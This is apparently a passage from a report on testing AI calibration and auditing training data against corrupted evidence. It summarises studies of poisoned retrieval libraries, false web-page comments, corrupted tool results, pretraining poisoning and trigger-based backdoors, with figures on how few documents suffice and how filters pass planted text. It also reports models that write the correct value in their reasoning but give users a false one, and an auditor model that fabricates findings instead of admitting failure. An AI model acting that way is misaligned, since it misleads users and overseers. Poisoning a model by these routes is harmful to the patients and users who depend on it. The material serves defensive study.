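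Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, ask whether a contract could be one that experts accept and charlatans turn down. If experts differ only in what they already know, it can't, because a charlatan would accept any contract that every expert would accept. Such a contract is possible if experts can learn more. In their contract, an adviser receives a fee, names the outcome that seems least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens.

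Whitmeyer and Zhang give an example with two outcomes and two theories, each of which gives a different outcome a probability of 3/4. A pilot study points to the correct theory three times in four. An expert who runs the study has a 3/8 chance of paying the penalty, compared with 1/2 for a charlatan who can't run it and thinks the outcomes equally likely. Suppose the fee is 45, the penalty is 100 and the study costs 5. The expert expects 45 − 37.5 − 5 = 2.5 and accepts, while the charlatan expects 45 − 50 = −5 and declines. But a charlatan who believes that one outcome has only a 30% chance would still accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter charlatans of every opinion.

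This idea of expertise fits an assistant whose main skill is looking things up. The assistant's seller, not the assistant itself, can refuse a contract. The hospital would still need a trustworthy way to determine whether the penalty was due.

### How far the theorems apply to AI systems

The theorems show what a forecaster could do, but they are not experimental findings about language models. The models tested on prediction-market questions were too badly calibrated to have been passing a calibration test strategically. A model that answers a fixed list of questions without learning the outcomes lacks the feedback that Foster and Vohra's forecaster relies on.

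A company could produce a similar result without intending to cheat. Suppose it adds software that sets the assistant's stated confidence to the share of recent answers that pharmacists marked right. The software needs no medical information. If an outdated guideline cuts accuracy from 90% to 80%, the stated confidence soon falls to 80% and calibration recovers, but the guideline is still in the library. The pharmacists see an accurate average but can't tell from it which patients are at risk.

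Random forecasts can't make an assistant's doses correct. If the pharmacists require calibrated confidence and also require 95% of doses to be correct, an assistant that knows nothing will fail. But an assistant with good evidence on most drugs and false evidence on one may still pass.

### What the tester can see

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, study how a tester's access to a predictor affects the faults that the tester can find. A program gives each patient a probability of surviving for five years. A medical board sees patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes simulated from the program's probabilities. The program passes if, for every test A in a chosen class,

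|P(A accepts a file with a real outcome) − P(A accepts a file with a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

For example, a test might accept the file of every patient over 80 who survived. If 10% of the patients are over 80, 40% of them survive and the program predicts 60%, the test accepts 4% of the real files and 6% of the simulated ones.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

| Access | What the board sees | What the tests amount to |
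|---|---|---|
| None | Patients and outcomes | Checking the average prediction for each group |
| Samples | Also the program's prediction for each of those patients | Multicalibration |
| Queries | Also its predictions for any other patients the board describes | Stronger than multicalibration |
| Code | The program itself | The strongest tests of the four |

Queries help because the board can use the program's answers on simpler cases to check its answers on harder ones. For the first two levels, there is always a program that passes and is only moderately more complex than the tests. Dwork and colleagues prove that such a program doesn't always exist once the board can make queries, assuming that a well-studied problem of counting patterns in networks is as hard as it appears. They conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a program, not just read its past predictions. But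 even the highest level of access covers only the program, not the data used to build it.

Passing doesn't prove that the program is correct, either. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible test can tell them apart. A program that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival will pass.

The tolerance ε also limits what the board can detect. If a program is exactly right about 99% of patients, the acceptance rates can't differ by more than 0.01, however wrong the program is about the rest. With ε = 0.01, it would pass at all four levels.

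### The arithmetic of rare corruption

Suppose the hospital assistant gives 10,000 answers, all with 95% confidence. Someone has altered the library's page on one drug, and the assistant gets all 100 questions about that drug wrong.

| Answers | Number | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered drug | 100 | 0 | 0% | 95 points |
| All others | 9,900 | 9,405 | 95% | 0 points |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,405 | 94.05% | 0.95 points |

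Every answer has the same confidence, so the ECE is the overall gap of 0.95 points, which would look excellent in a published table. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) makes the same point about a disease predictor that is miscalibrated for a small group of patients with a particular medical history.

A small sample of answers wouldn't show this gap reliably. Let p be the confidence and f the share of corrupted answers, so that the gap is pf. If the assistant were calibrated, the standard error of its measured accuracy over n answers would be √(p(1 − p)/n). The gap equals two standard errors when

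n = 4(1 − p)/(pf²)

For p = 0.95 and f = 0.01, this is about 2,100 answers. If only one answer in 1,000 is corrupted, it is about 210,000, because detecting a fault ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many answers. With these sample sizes, the measured gap has only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors. To raise that chance to 80% in the first case, the pharmacists would have to mark roughly 4,500 answers.

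Marking 3,000 answers would probably turn up at least one of the one-in-1,000 errors, as calculated earlier, but it would be mixed in with about 150 ordinary mistakes.

Slight underconfidence on other questions can hide the fault. If the assistant answers 96% of the other 9,900 questions correctly, it gets 9,504 right, and its overall accuracy is 95.04%. The ECE then falls to 0.04 points, although every answer about the altered drug is still wrong.

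### Scoring the affected drug separately

If the pharmacists know which drug to suspect, they need only a few questions. An assistant that is right 95% of the time on independent questions would get three in a row wrong only once in 8,000 attempts. If they know only that one of the hospital's 100 drugs may be affected, they can ask three questions about each. That takes 300 answers instead of 2,100, with about a 1% chance of a false alarm among the unaffected drugs.

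Sorting the mistakes in a random sample by drug also works. Among 500 answers, the pharmacists should find about 25 ordinary mistakes spread over the other 99 drugs and about five more that all concern the altered one. Overall accuracy would be about 94%, which a calibrated assistant could easily score by chance, but five mistakes about the same drug would stand out.

Detecting narrower faults requires dividing the questions into more groups. Suppose the altered page gives a wrong dose for only one of ten types of patient, so that about one answer in 1,000 is corrupted. Asking three questions about each combination of drug and patient type takes 3,000 questions, still far fewer than 210,000. But if the error arises only when a patient takes two particular drugs together, testing each of the 4,950 possible pairs of the 100 drugs three times takes almost 15,000 questions. A log of recently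 edited pages could reduce the number of pairs to test to a handful.

### Reference answers with the same fault

These calculations assume that the pharmacists know the right dose. If they instead marked the answers against a reference copied from the altered page, they would count all 100 wrong answers as right. Measured accuracy would become 9,505 out of 10,000, or 95.05%, and the ECE would drop from 0.95 to 0.05 percentage points. Marking more answers would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

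Scoring the drug separately no longer exposes the fault, because the assistant appears to get all 100 questions right. The perfect score could be a clue, since an assistant that is right 95% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of answering 100 independent questions without a mistake. But an assistant could also easily get every question right if the drug has one simple standard dose.

The faulty reference would also penalise a better assistant. An assistant with the correct page that is right 95% of the time on every drug would lose credit for its 95 correct answers about the drug whose page was altered. Its measured accuracy would be about 94.05%, a point below the corrupted assistant's, so a hospital choosing between them by this score would buy the worse assistant.

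Someone testing a weather forecaster can observe the weather directly, so the theorems about uninformed forecasters can assume that the outcomes are known. But reference answers about medicine often come from the same literature that AI systems use, as the bixonimania case showed.

If the pharmacists compared their reference with an independent one, drug by drug, they would find the altered dose without asking the assistant anything, but they would be checking the evidence rather than the answers.

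## Does confidence fall when the evidence is bad?

Even with a faulty reference, the pharmacists would get a warning if the assistant's confidence dropped whenever its evidence was bad. Answers about the altered drug might have a confidence of 0.5 instead of 0.95, and someone would check them. Audits would then be much less necessary for judging calibration.

A model's confidence can't be expected to fall fully when a false page looks genuine and contradicts nothing else it has read, because the model has no way to detect the error. The fairest experiments therefore make the correct information available to the model, either elsewhere in the evidence or through what it learned in training. A drop in confidence is also a useful warning only if it occurs mainly on wrong answers. If confidence falls equally on right and wrong answers, users can tell that something is wrong but not which answers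 to distrust.

### Four fast decision models

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether confidence falls when the evidence is bad in four models built for quick decisions: Jev 1.13 and Jev 1.14 from TypeSafe AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1. These models choose from a list of actions and return a probability for each, without writing out any reasoning. Developers use such models to operate web browsers. TypeSafe trains Jev to make its probabilities match how often it is right.

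Each of the 1,440 invented tasks showed a web page with some numbers, a comment from an outsider and two to four buttons. The model had to click the right result, such as whether one number was larger than another. Li, Wu and colleagues ran every task three times and changed only the comment. It was neutral, or it gave a false result, or it gave a false account of what the numbers meant. The true numbers stayed on the page throughout. The averages over the four models were:

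| Comment | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91.0% | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| False result | 48.5% | 84.6% | 36.7% |
| False account of the numbers | 37.3% | 72.4% | 36.1% |

Confidence fell by only 4 points when accuracy fell by 42, and by 16 when accuracy fell by 54. Two models did better against one kind of falsehood but badly against the other. Jev 1.14 mostly resisted false results, with an ECE of 6.9%, but its ECE was 52.8% with false accounts. Luna Decisions became much less confident when it read false accounts, with an ECE of 11.8%, but its ECE was 45.7% with false results. A test with only one kind of corruption could therefore have made either model look safe.

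A common safeguard is to act only on answers above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person. For Jev 1.13, this worked very well on neutral pages and backfired on corrupted ones. The share of errors among the accepted answers was:

| Threshold | Neutral | False result | False account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.7% | 75.3% | 83.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.2% | 95.9% | 90.6% |

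The false comments still lowered the probability of the correct button in 87% to 99% of the tasks that a model had originally got right, depending on the model and the kind of comment. But a user sees only one version of the page, so they can't compare the probabilities with and without the false comment.

A drop in overall confidence could reveal widespread corruption. Jev 1.13 gave 76% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.95 on neutral pages, compared with 34% and 24% on the two kinds of corrupted page. A hospital that tracked this share would notice such a change. But if only one page in 100 were corrupted, as in the earlier example of one altered drug, the share would fall by only about half a percentage point, which would be hard to notice.

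### A library of building regulations

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tests a system closer to the hospital assistant. The system answers questions about British building rules by searching official documents. The study asked it 150 questions three times each, first with clean documents and then with false passages added to the index. The model rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

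| Measure | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the top rating | 95% | 75% |
| Share of those that were correct | 91.4% | 61.6% |
| ECE | 0.104 | 0.309 |
| AUROC | 0.650 | 0.489 |

The confidence ratings fell, as they should have, but their AUROC was 0.489, so right answers were about as likely as wrong ones to get low ratings. A building inspector could see from the drop that the system had become less confident, but not which answers to check.

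The wording of the answers also gave little sign that the evidence was bad. In a separate comparison, corrupting the evidence cut accuracy from 89.6% to 68.0%, but the share of strongly worded answers fell only from 62.8% to 58.6%.

He also used a second program to check whether the cited passages supported each answer. When the retrieved documents were unfiltered, this program's confidence had an AUROC of 0.21, so it tended to be higher for wrong answers, because the false passages supported them. Checking an answer against its own sources can therefore add to false confidence when the sources are corrupt. The thesis covers one system with one underlying model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

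### Altered video, sound and measurements

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, tested ten models that take in video, sound and text together. At first, all three showed the same thing, such as a barking dog, and the question asked for a fact about it. The experimenters then replaced one, two or all three with unrelated material. When they replaced all three, human annotators thought declining to answer was right in about 98% of cases.

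With nothing replaced, Gemini 2.5 was right 96.5% of the time and its mean confidence was 99.7%. With two of the three replaced, its accuracy fell to 70.5% but its confidence only to 98.5%. The confidence of a smaller model, Uni-MoE-2, fell more, from 92% to 68% when all three were replaced, but its accuracy dropped further, from 89% to 44%. When nothing matched, no model declined to answer as often as the annotators thought it should.

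Replacing only the text with false text lowered accuracy by 19.5 points on average, while replacing only the video lowered it by 6.1 and replacing only the sound barely lowered it. These figures come from artificially generated clips, but results with real recordings were similar.

Confidence can also stay high when the evidence is bad. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use were reliable. To produce unreliable forecasts, the researchers changed the record of past consumption to values that didn't fit the season and reran the forecasting program. The models recognised only 30% of these forecasts as unreliable, and only 15% when they also read an AI-written explanation of the forecast. Their mean confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5, whether or not the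 data had been altered.

On the altered data, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. Somers' D, a measure of rank agreement that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.44 without the explanation and −0.37 with it. For answers that are either right or wrong, Somers' D usually equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so these values would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.28 and 0.32. This may be because the models were more confident when they approved a forecast than when they objected to it, and every approval of an altered forecast was a mistake.

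### When more evidence raises confidence

In several experiments, confidence rose simply because the model had more to read. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a passage containing the right answer, then added two more passages. When the added passages were irrelevant, average confidence rose. When they contradicted the right answer, confidence stayed about the same but calibration became much worse. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) similarly reports that models gave the same partial solution higher confidence, on average, when the prompt contained additional context.

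Lukassen and colleagues also tested explanations that belonged to a different forecast. Mean confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with a mismatched one, while accuracy barely changed. The increase with mismatched explanations was just short of statistical significance, so this is weaker evidence than their result on altered data.

The kind of tool a model uses may also affect its confidence in wrong answers. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without tools, looking only at questions it got wrong in every setting. On one set of factual questions, its confidence rose from 0.88 without tools to 0.95 after training with a search tool. On a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.89 after training with a tool that runs code. Xuan and colleagues attribute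 the difference to the fact that search results are noisy, whereas running code gives definite feedback. But the questions changed along with the tool, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the questions.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, tested twelve frontier models on questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a probability, search for more information or decline. They gave a probability 24.5% of the time with no market data, 37.6% with real data and 36.8% with entirely fabricated data. Their willingness to answer therefore didn't show whether the data were real.

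The probabilities the models gave were less misleading to a user than the fact that they had answered. In the original version of the experiment, models answered 54.0% of the questions when they saw a full set of market data, but gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50% in only 7.5% of cases. Most answers were therefore close to 50%, which is reasonable for a short-term share price.

*TimeSeek* (2026) found that search consistently helped AI forecasters on economic and sports questions but was often neutral or harmful on politics, science and technology. An assessor therefore can't assume that adding documents will make confidence either better or worse.

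### Noticing a flaw but still trusting the source

A flaw in the evidence can lower a model's confidence only if the model takes the flaw into account. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) studied this with six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. Each model read a workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. In some discussions, one source supported its figure with impossible statistics.

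In the customer example, a survey of 2,400 people had a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. For a share of 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide. When the models reviewed this claim alone, each identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. They caught a subtler flaw in a marketing study only 0% to 23% of the time. They also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so their objections alone would not have separated good statistics from bad.

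When the models had to combine all four sources, adding valid statistics to a source made it more influential, and adding impossible statistics had about 74% of that effect. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its written reasoning on the customer example, but still endorsed the source in almost half of those cases.

In Pradhan and Goley's study, two models discounted impossible statistics more than valid ones when prompted to check them, although the paper concludes that such prompts produce general scepticism instead of better judgement. The study measures a source's influence on a scale where 0 means that the model's estimate matches the average of the other sources and 1 means that it matches the suspect source. When Opus 4.5 was prompted to check whether the numbers were consistent, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while that of valid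 statistics fell only from 0.68 to 0.63. GPT-5.4 showed a similar difference only when given a checklist of the exact errors to look for, which a real user wouldn't have. The study measured how much weight the models gave each source, not how confident they said they were.

### Tests of stronger models

Most of the experiments that measured confidence directly used models that were small, older or designed for speed. Other studies tested more capable models but measured how often those models repeated false material rather than their confidence.

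Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what 14 models received from web searches, from other AI systems and from programs that run code. When search results contained plausible errors, the models repeated them 68% of the time, and 56% of the time on questions they could answer correctly without searching. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated the errors about half the time, and 33% to 40% of the time when they had known the answer.

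Following a search result can be correct, because the answers to some of these questions change over time. But among the original 14 models, the rate was above one half even for facts that never change and that the models had already answered correctly. Some models wrote the correct value in their reasoning and then gave the user the false one, and they rarely mentioned the conflict. Someone reading only the final answers would have missed the warning in the reasoning.

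*When Tools Lie* (2026) tested Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet on mathematics problems with false tool results. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku and to 81.5% for Sonnet. With fewer than 30 corrupted trials per model, the 95% intervals overlap widely (55% to 86% for Haiku, 67% to 96% for Sonnet), so the difference is weak evidence that the stronger model was more resistant.

None of these experiments included the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Newer models may handle conflicting evidence better, but the results for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 are a reason to test this before relying on it.

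### Brief reasoning

Letting a model reason can prevent many of these errors. Li, Wu and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a general chat model built on the same base model, on 48 of their tasks, each with both kinds of false comment. They told the models to weigh outside information against the original records.

| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy on corrupted pages | Mean time |
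|---|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 38.5% | 0.29 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, none | 68.8% | 1.19 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, low | 95.8% | 1.94 s |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 99.0% | 1.87 s |

Reasoning accounted for only part of the rise in accuracy from 38.5% to 95.8%. Switching to the chat model without reasoning raised accuracy by 30 points, and low-effort reasoning, which averaged fewer than 30 tokens per response, added another 27. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6 Luna was less confident in its remaining mistakes, because it measured only accuracy, attack success and cost.

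Reasoning also helped in the tests by Yang and colleagues, but less. The larger of two Qwen models repeated plausible false search results 76% of the time without reasoning and 58% with it. The smaller model's rate fell from 82% to 63%.

Reasoning can make a model's confidence less informative. When Al Nazi and colleagues asked models to reason step by step, most became better at deciding when to decline. But six of the eight models with available probabilities then gave almost every answer close to 100% confidence, however much of the evidence was false. This may be partly because the experimenters measured confidence as the probability of the chosen answer letter, which is nearly certain once a model has written out its conclusion. Asking the model for its confidence or sampling several complete answers might give a different result.

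### Training models to respond to noisy evidence

Developers can train confidence to respond better to evidence. SuffiCE, described earlier, did this for missing evidence. Xuan and colleagues instead trained three Qwen models of 3 to 7 billion parameters while they searched Wikipedia, and rewarded both correct answers and appropriate confidence. For confidence q, the reward is:

- 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²] for a right answer
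- −β₂q² for a wrong answer

The numbers β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence matters. A simpler reward based on the Brier score gives zero both to a right answer and to a wrong one if the model states no confidence in either. The new reward always gives a right answer at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so admitting ignorance never pays as well as being right. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at

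q = β₁p / [β₁p + β₂(1 − p)]

This equals p only when the two weights are the same, so unequal weights would encourage overconfidence or underconfidence. In the experiments, training cut ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17% relative to the comparison methods. However, Xuan and colleagues tested ordinary noisy searches, not deliberately falsified documents.

NOVA, published in January 2026, deals with false passages more directly. Liu and colleagues wanted a model to follow three rules:

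1. If passages contradict each other, rely on what it learned in training and state the confidence it would have without them.
2. Ignore irrelevant passages.
3. If no passage helps, answer from training.

They used another model to write contradictory, related and irrelevant passages for a set of questions. The model being trained then produced several responses to each question, judging the passages before giving an answer and a confidence figure. Liu and colleagues kept responses that judged the passages correctly, applied the relevant rule and had the best Brier score. About 2,000 examples remained for training. Average results on four sets of questions were:

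| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.407 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 0.437 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.723 |

Just putting the rules in the prompt lowered average ECE from 0.405 to 0.350, about half as much as training did. But it slightly lowered average AUROC, from 0.66 to 0.64, while training raised it to 0.73. Training made the models better at telling right answers from wrong ones as well as less overconfident. The gains carried over to passages found by an ordinary search program, where NOVA cut ECE by 39% on average.

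The trained models were still poorly calibrated. All four had an average ECE above 0.25 in the main test, which Liu and colleagues call unsatisfactory. They tested only open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions with short answers, and the training passages were artificial. They note that real search errors may be subtler, especially in specialised fields such as medicine.

The first rule can also give the wrong result. If a hospital adds a new guideline but leaves the old one in its library, the two will conflict, and a model that falls back on its training may give the outdated dose. Its confidence should then be no higher than it would be without the documents, but it could still be high. NOVA's training also doesn't directly prepare a model for an altered page that is the hospital's only page on a drug, because the training examples always paired a contradictory passage with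 one that supported the right answer.

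## Auditing training data

NOVA teaches a model to fall back on its training when documents conflict, which works only if that training was sound. The hospital can inspect its own library, but it usually can't see the text its supplier's model learned from. Supporters of a pipeline audit think inspecting this text would find faults that testing the answers misses.

### Medical misinformation in The Pile

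Both sides of the dispute can cite *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, in which Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated data poisoning in The Pile, a public collection of text often used to train language models. They replaced some of the text with false medical articles, trained models on the result, and had people judge what the models wrote about medical topics. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make a 4-billion-parameter model write harmful passages significantly more often. That model was trained on about 105 billion tokens, so the false text came to about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles of average length.

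The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual benchmarks, which included 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams. If their confidence on those questions didn't change either, their calibration scores would have stayed the same. This supports auditing the data.

The case for judging answers rests on a second result. Alber and colleagues also built a program that screens what a model writes, without access to its training data. It works in three steps:

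1. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple statements, each consisting of two medical concepts and the relation between them, such as "may treat".
2. The program finds the closest match for each statement among the concepts and relations in a medical knowledge graph, which holds 416,302 statements.
3. If the graph doesn't contain the matched statement, the program marks the original as false. It reverses this verdict for negative statements, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke".

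The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, but it also flagged many harmless ones. The supplement by Alber and colleagues gives a precision of 80.3%, meaning that about four in five flagged passages were harmful, and an overall accuracy of 78.1%. These figures are enough to calculate the share of harmless passages it flagged. Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful. The screen missed 0.081h and wrongly flagged 0.919h × 0.197/0.803 = 0.225h. Together these errors make up 21.9% of all passages, so h is about 0.71, and the screen must have flagged about 56% of the harmless passages.

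A hospital would see far fewer harmful passages than that. If 100 of 10,000 were harmful and the same rates held, the screen would catch 92 and flag about 5,600 harmless ones. With that many false alarms, the screen is more useful as evidence that answers can reveal poisoning than as a filter for a busy pharmacy.

The benchmark result shows that the exam questions were a poor test, but it doesn't show that every test of answers would fail. People found the harm by reading what the models wrote, but they knew which topics to ask about. The screen can be used without knowing the topics, but software compiled its knowledge graph from PubMed, so the graph could contain errors from the medical literature.

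A poisoned model still has to be repaired after the harm is found. Alber and colleagues tried telling poisoned models to follow the best evidence, giving them relevant PubMed abstracts, and training them further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a hospital assistant with that training might respond better.

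### False facts that survive a direct question

An assessor who suspects that a model was trained on a particular false fact can ask the model about it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether the answer predicts how the model will use the fact. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matched copies on the true versions. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the true and false capitals.

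They also had the models play a game with eight city cards. The model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was among four of the cards, and a fixed rule chose a card from its answers. The rule could correct any single wrong answer. With 1,000 statements per country, four of the models gave these results:

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False card chosen, after true / false training | Game accuracy, after true / false training |
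|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

Direct questions almost always exposed the false training, but the training changed far fewer decisions. The game's error correction explains part of the difference. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it chose the false card only 10 points more often, so the false facts also led to other wrong choices.

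Direct questions worked less well when there were fewer false statements. With 500 per country, the two smallest Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the true card to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the larger model. In these cases, the training had greatly narrowed the models' preference for the true capital without reversing it. An assessor who recorded only which capital scored higher would have missed the change, but comparing the probabilities with those of a clean model could have revealed it.

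A general benchmark was again uninformative. Qwen3.5 9B scored 4.39 points lower on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, after training on false capitals. But the copy trained on true capitals scored only 0.31 points higher than this, a difference that could easily be chance. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the extra training rather than the falsehoods.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires containing the false claim that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, of whom 24 were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After training on these posts, the models claimed there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 claims were in answers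 to prompts that did not mention arson. Some models repeated the story without the inflated figure, so an assessor who checked only the number would have missed the error. Open-ended requests, such as for a public briefing, led the models to repeat the story.

### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that one kind of attack takes roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size, rather than a fixed share of its training data. Larger models are therefore not protected by having more training data. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents taught a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In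 this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish.

A hundred poisoned documents didn't create the backdoor, but 250 did in models of every size tested, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The models behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary tests of their answers could easily have missed the backdoor.

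The figure of 250 doesn't directly apply to false medical facts. A backdoor links a distinctive phrase to a distinctive response, and almost nothing in the clean text contradicts that link, whereas a false dose has to compete with every document that gives the correct dose. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language.

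The result also shows how hard it is to inspect training data by sampling. If documents in the largest training set averaged 1,000 tokens, the set would contain 260 million of them. An auditor would have to read about 3 million, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of the 250.

### What ordinary filters remove

Developers already filter web text before training, which might remove planted material before anyone has to look for it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would get through. They considered text that outsiders add to websites they don't run, and simulated its path on stored copies of pages without posting anything on live sites. The probability that such text reaches the training data is a product of three others:

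P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

Their estimates were 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to 0.13%. The 5.5% is the share of pages that passed three filters. Simple rules on matters such as length, repetition and blocked addresses kept 28.8% of the pages, a language check kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder.

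An inclusion rate of 0.13% across a whole web crawl would affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3, the open training set whose filters the study used. The filters also did little to distinguish the planted text. They passed 7.2% of comparable pages with their original text, which Graf and colleagues don't consider significantly different from the rate for pages with planted text. The filters judge the quality of a whole page, so a false sentence on a well-written page can pass. Other developers' filters might remove more planted text or less.

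Graf and colleagues then trained models on text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.001% of the training tokens, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After both models were trained to follow instructions, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%. The later training removed most of the effect here, and it generally removed more of it in larger models, although the largest tested had only 1.3 billion parameters.

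Better filters could handle text from outsiders separately from the rest of the page, or flag text added between crawls. Auditors can also assess whole sources without reading individual documents. Alber and colleagues sorted The Pile's sources by whether anyone vetted contributions, classing general web pages and YouTube subtitles as vulnerable and PubMed as stable. This requires only a list of sources, but it is crude because vetting can fail. They counted Wikipedia as stable because its volunteers usually correct vandalism, but some may remain, and bixonimania reached a peer-reviewed journal.

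### Using a model to review documents

A language model can read far more documents than a person can. In a typical review, the model reads one document or a small batch at a time and rates how suspicious each one is, and the documents with the highest ratings go to human reviewers. The model can look for false claims, which the quality filters don't check for.

False alarms are a problem at this scale. If a reviewer caught all 250 poisoned documents among 260 million but wrongly flagged just 1% of the others, people would have to check 2.6 million harmless documents. Restricting the review to documents about drug doses or from vulnerable sources would make the task more manageable.

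The reviewer may also invent its findings. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "improvements" changed to "deteriorations") and an absurd insertion. A model then looked for the 180 errors in 60 of the papers, in batches of three different sizes. When it had too much to read, it wrote fluent findings about errors that didn't exist, in the style of those it had been told to expect, instead of reporting that it had failed.

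A simple program can catch many inventions of this kind by checking whether the passage the reviewer quotes is in the document. Known errors planted among the documents, like Lavinda's known-bad samples, show how many the reviewer misses. Neither check helps when the reviewer shares the false belief, for example because it learned the same outdated dose in its own training.

### Searching for matching text

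Instead of reading the training data from the beginning, an auditor can start with a suspicious answer and search for its source. *OLMoTrace* (2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developer publishes the training data. It searches trillions of tokens for exact matches to a response of about 450 tokens in 4.5 seconds on average. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a similar tool, SimpleTrace, which works as follows:

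1. Starting at each token of the answer, find the longest run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training data. Discard runs that lie inside longer ones.
2. Score each run by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and keep the rare ones. Three tokens that each make up 1% of the text score 10⁻⁶, while three that each make up 0.001% score 10⁻¹⁵.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each run that remains, with some of the surrounding text.

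If the assistant repeated an unusual sentence about cefepime, searching the training data for that sentence could find the article it came from. But the search would miss an article that gave the same wrong dose in different words. A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, since the model might have written the same sentence without being trained on that document. The method also requires an index of the training data, which most developers keep private.

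### Estimating a document's influence

An influence estimate approximates a document's causal effect on an answer, which is how much less likely the answer would be if the model had never trained on that document. Retraining the model without the document would measure this effect directly, but that would take a full training run for each document, so influence estimates use calculus instead.

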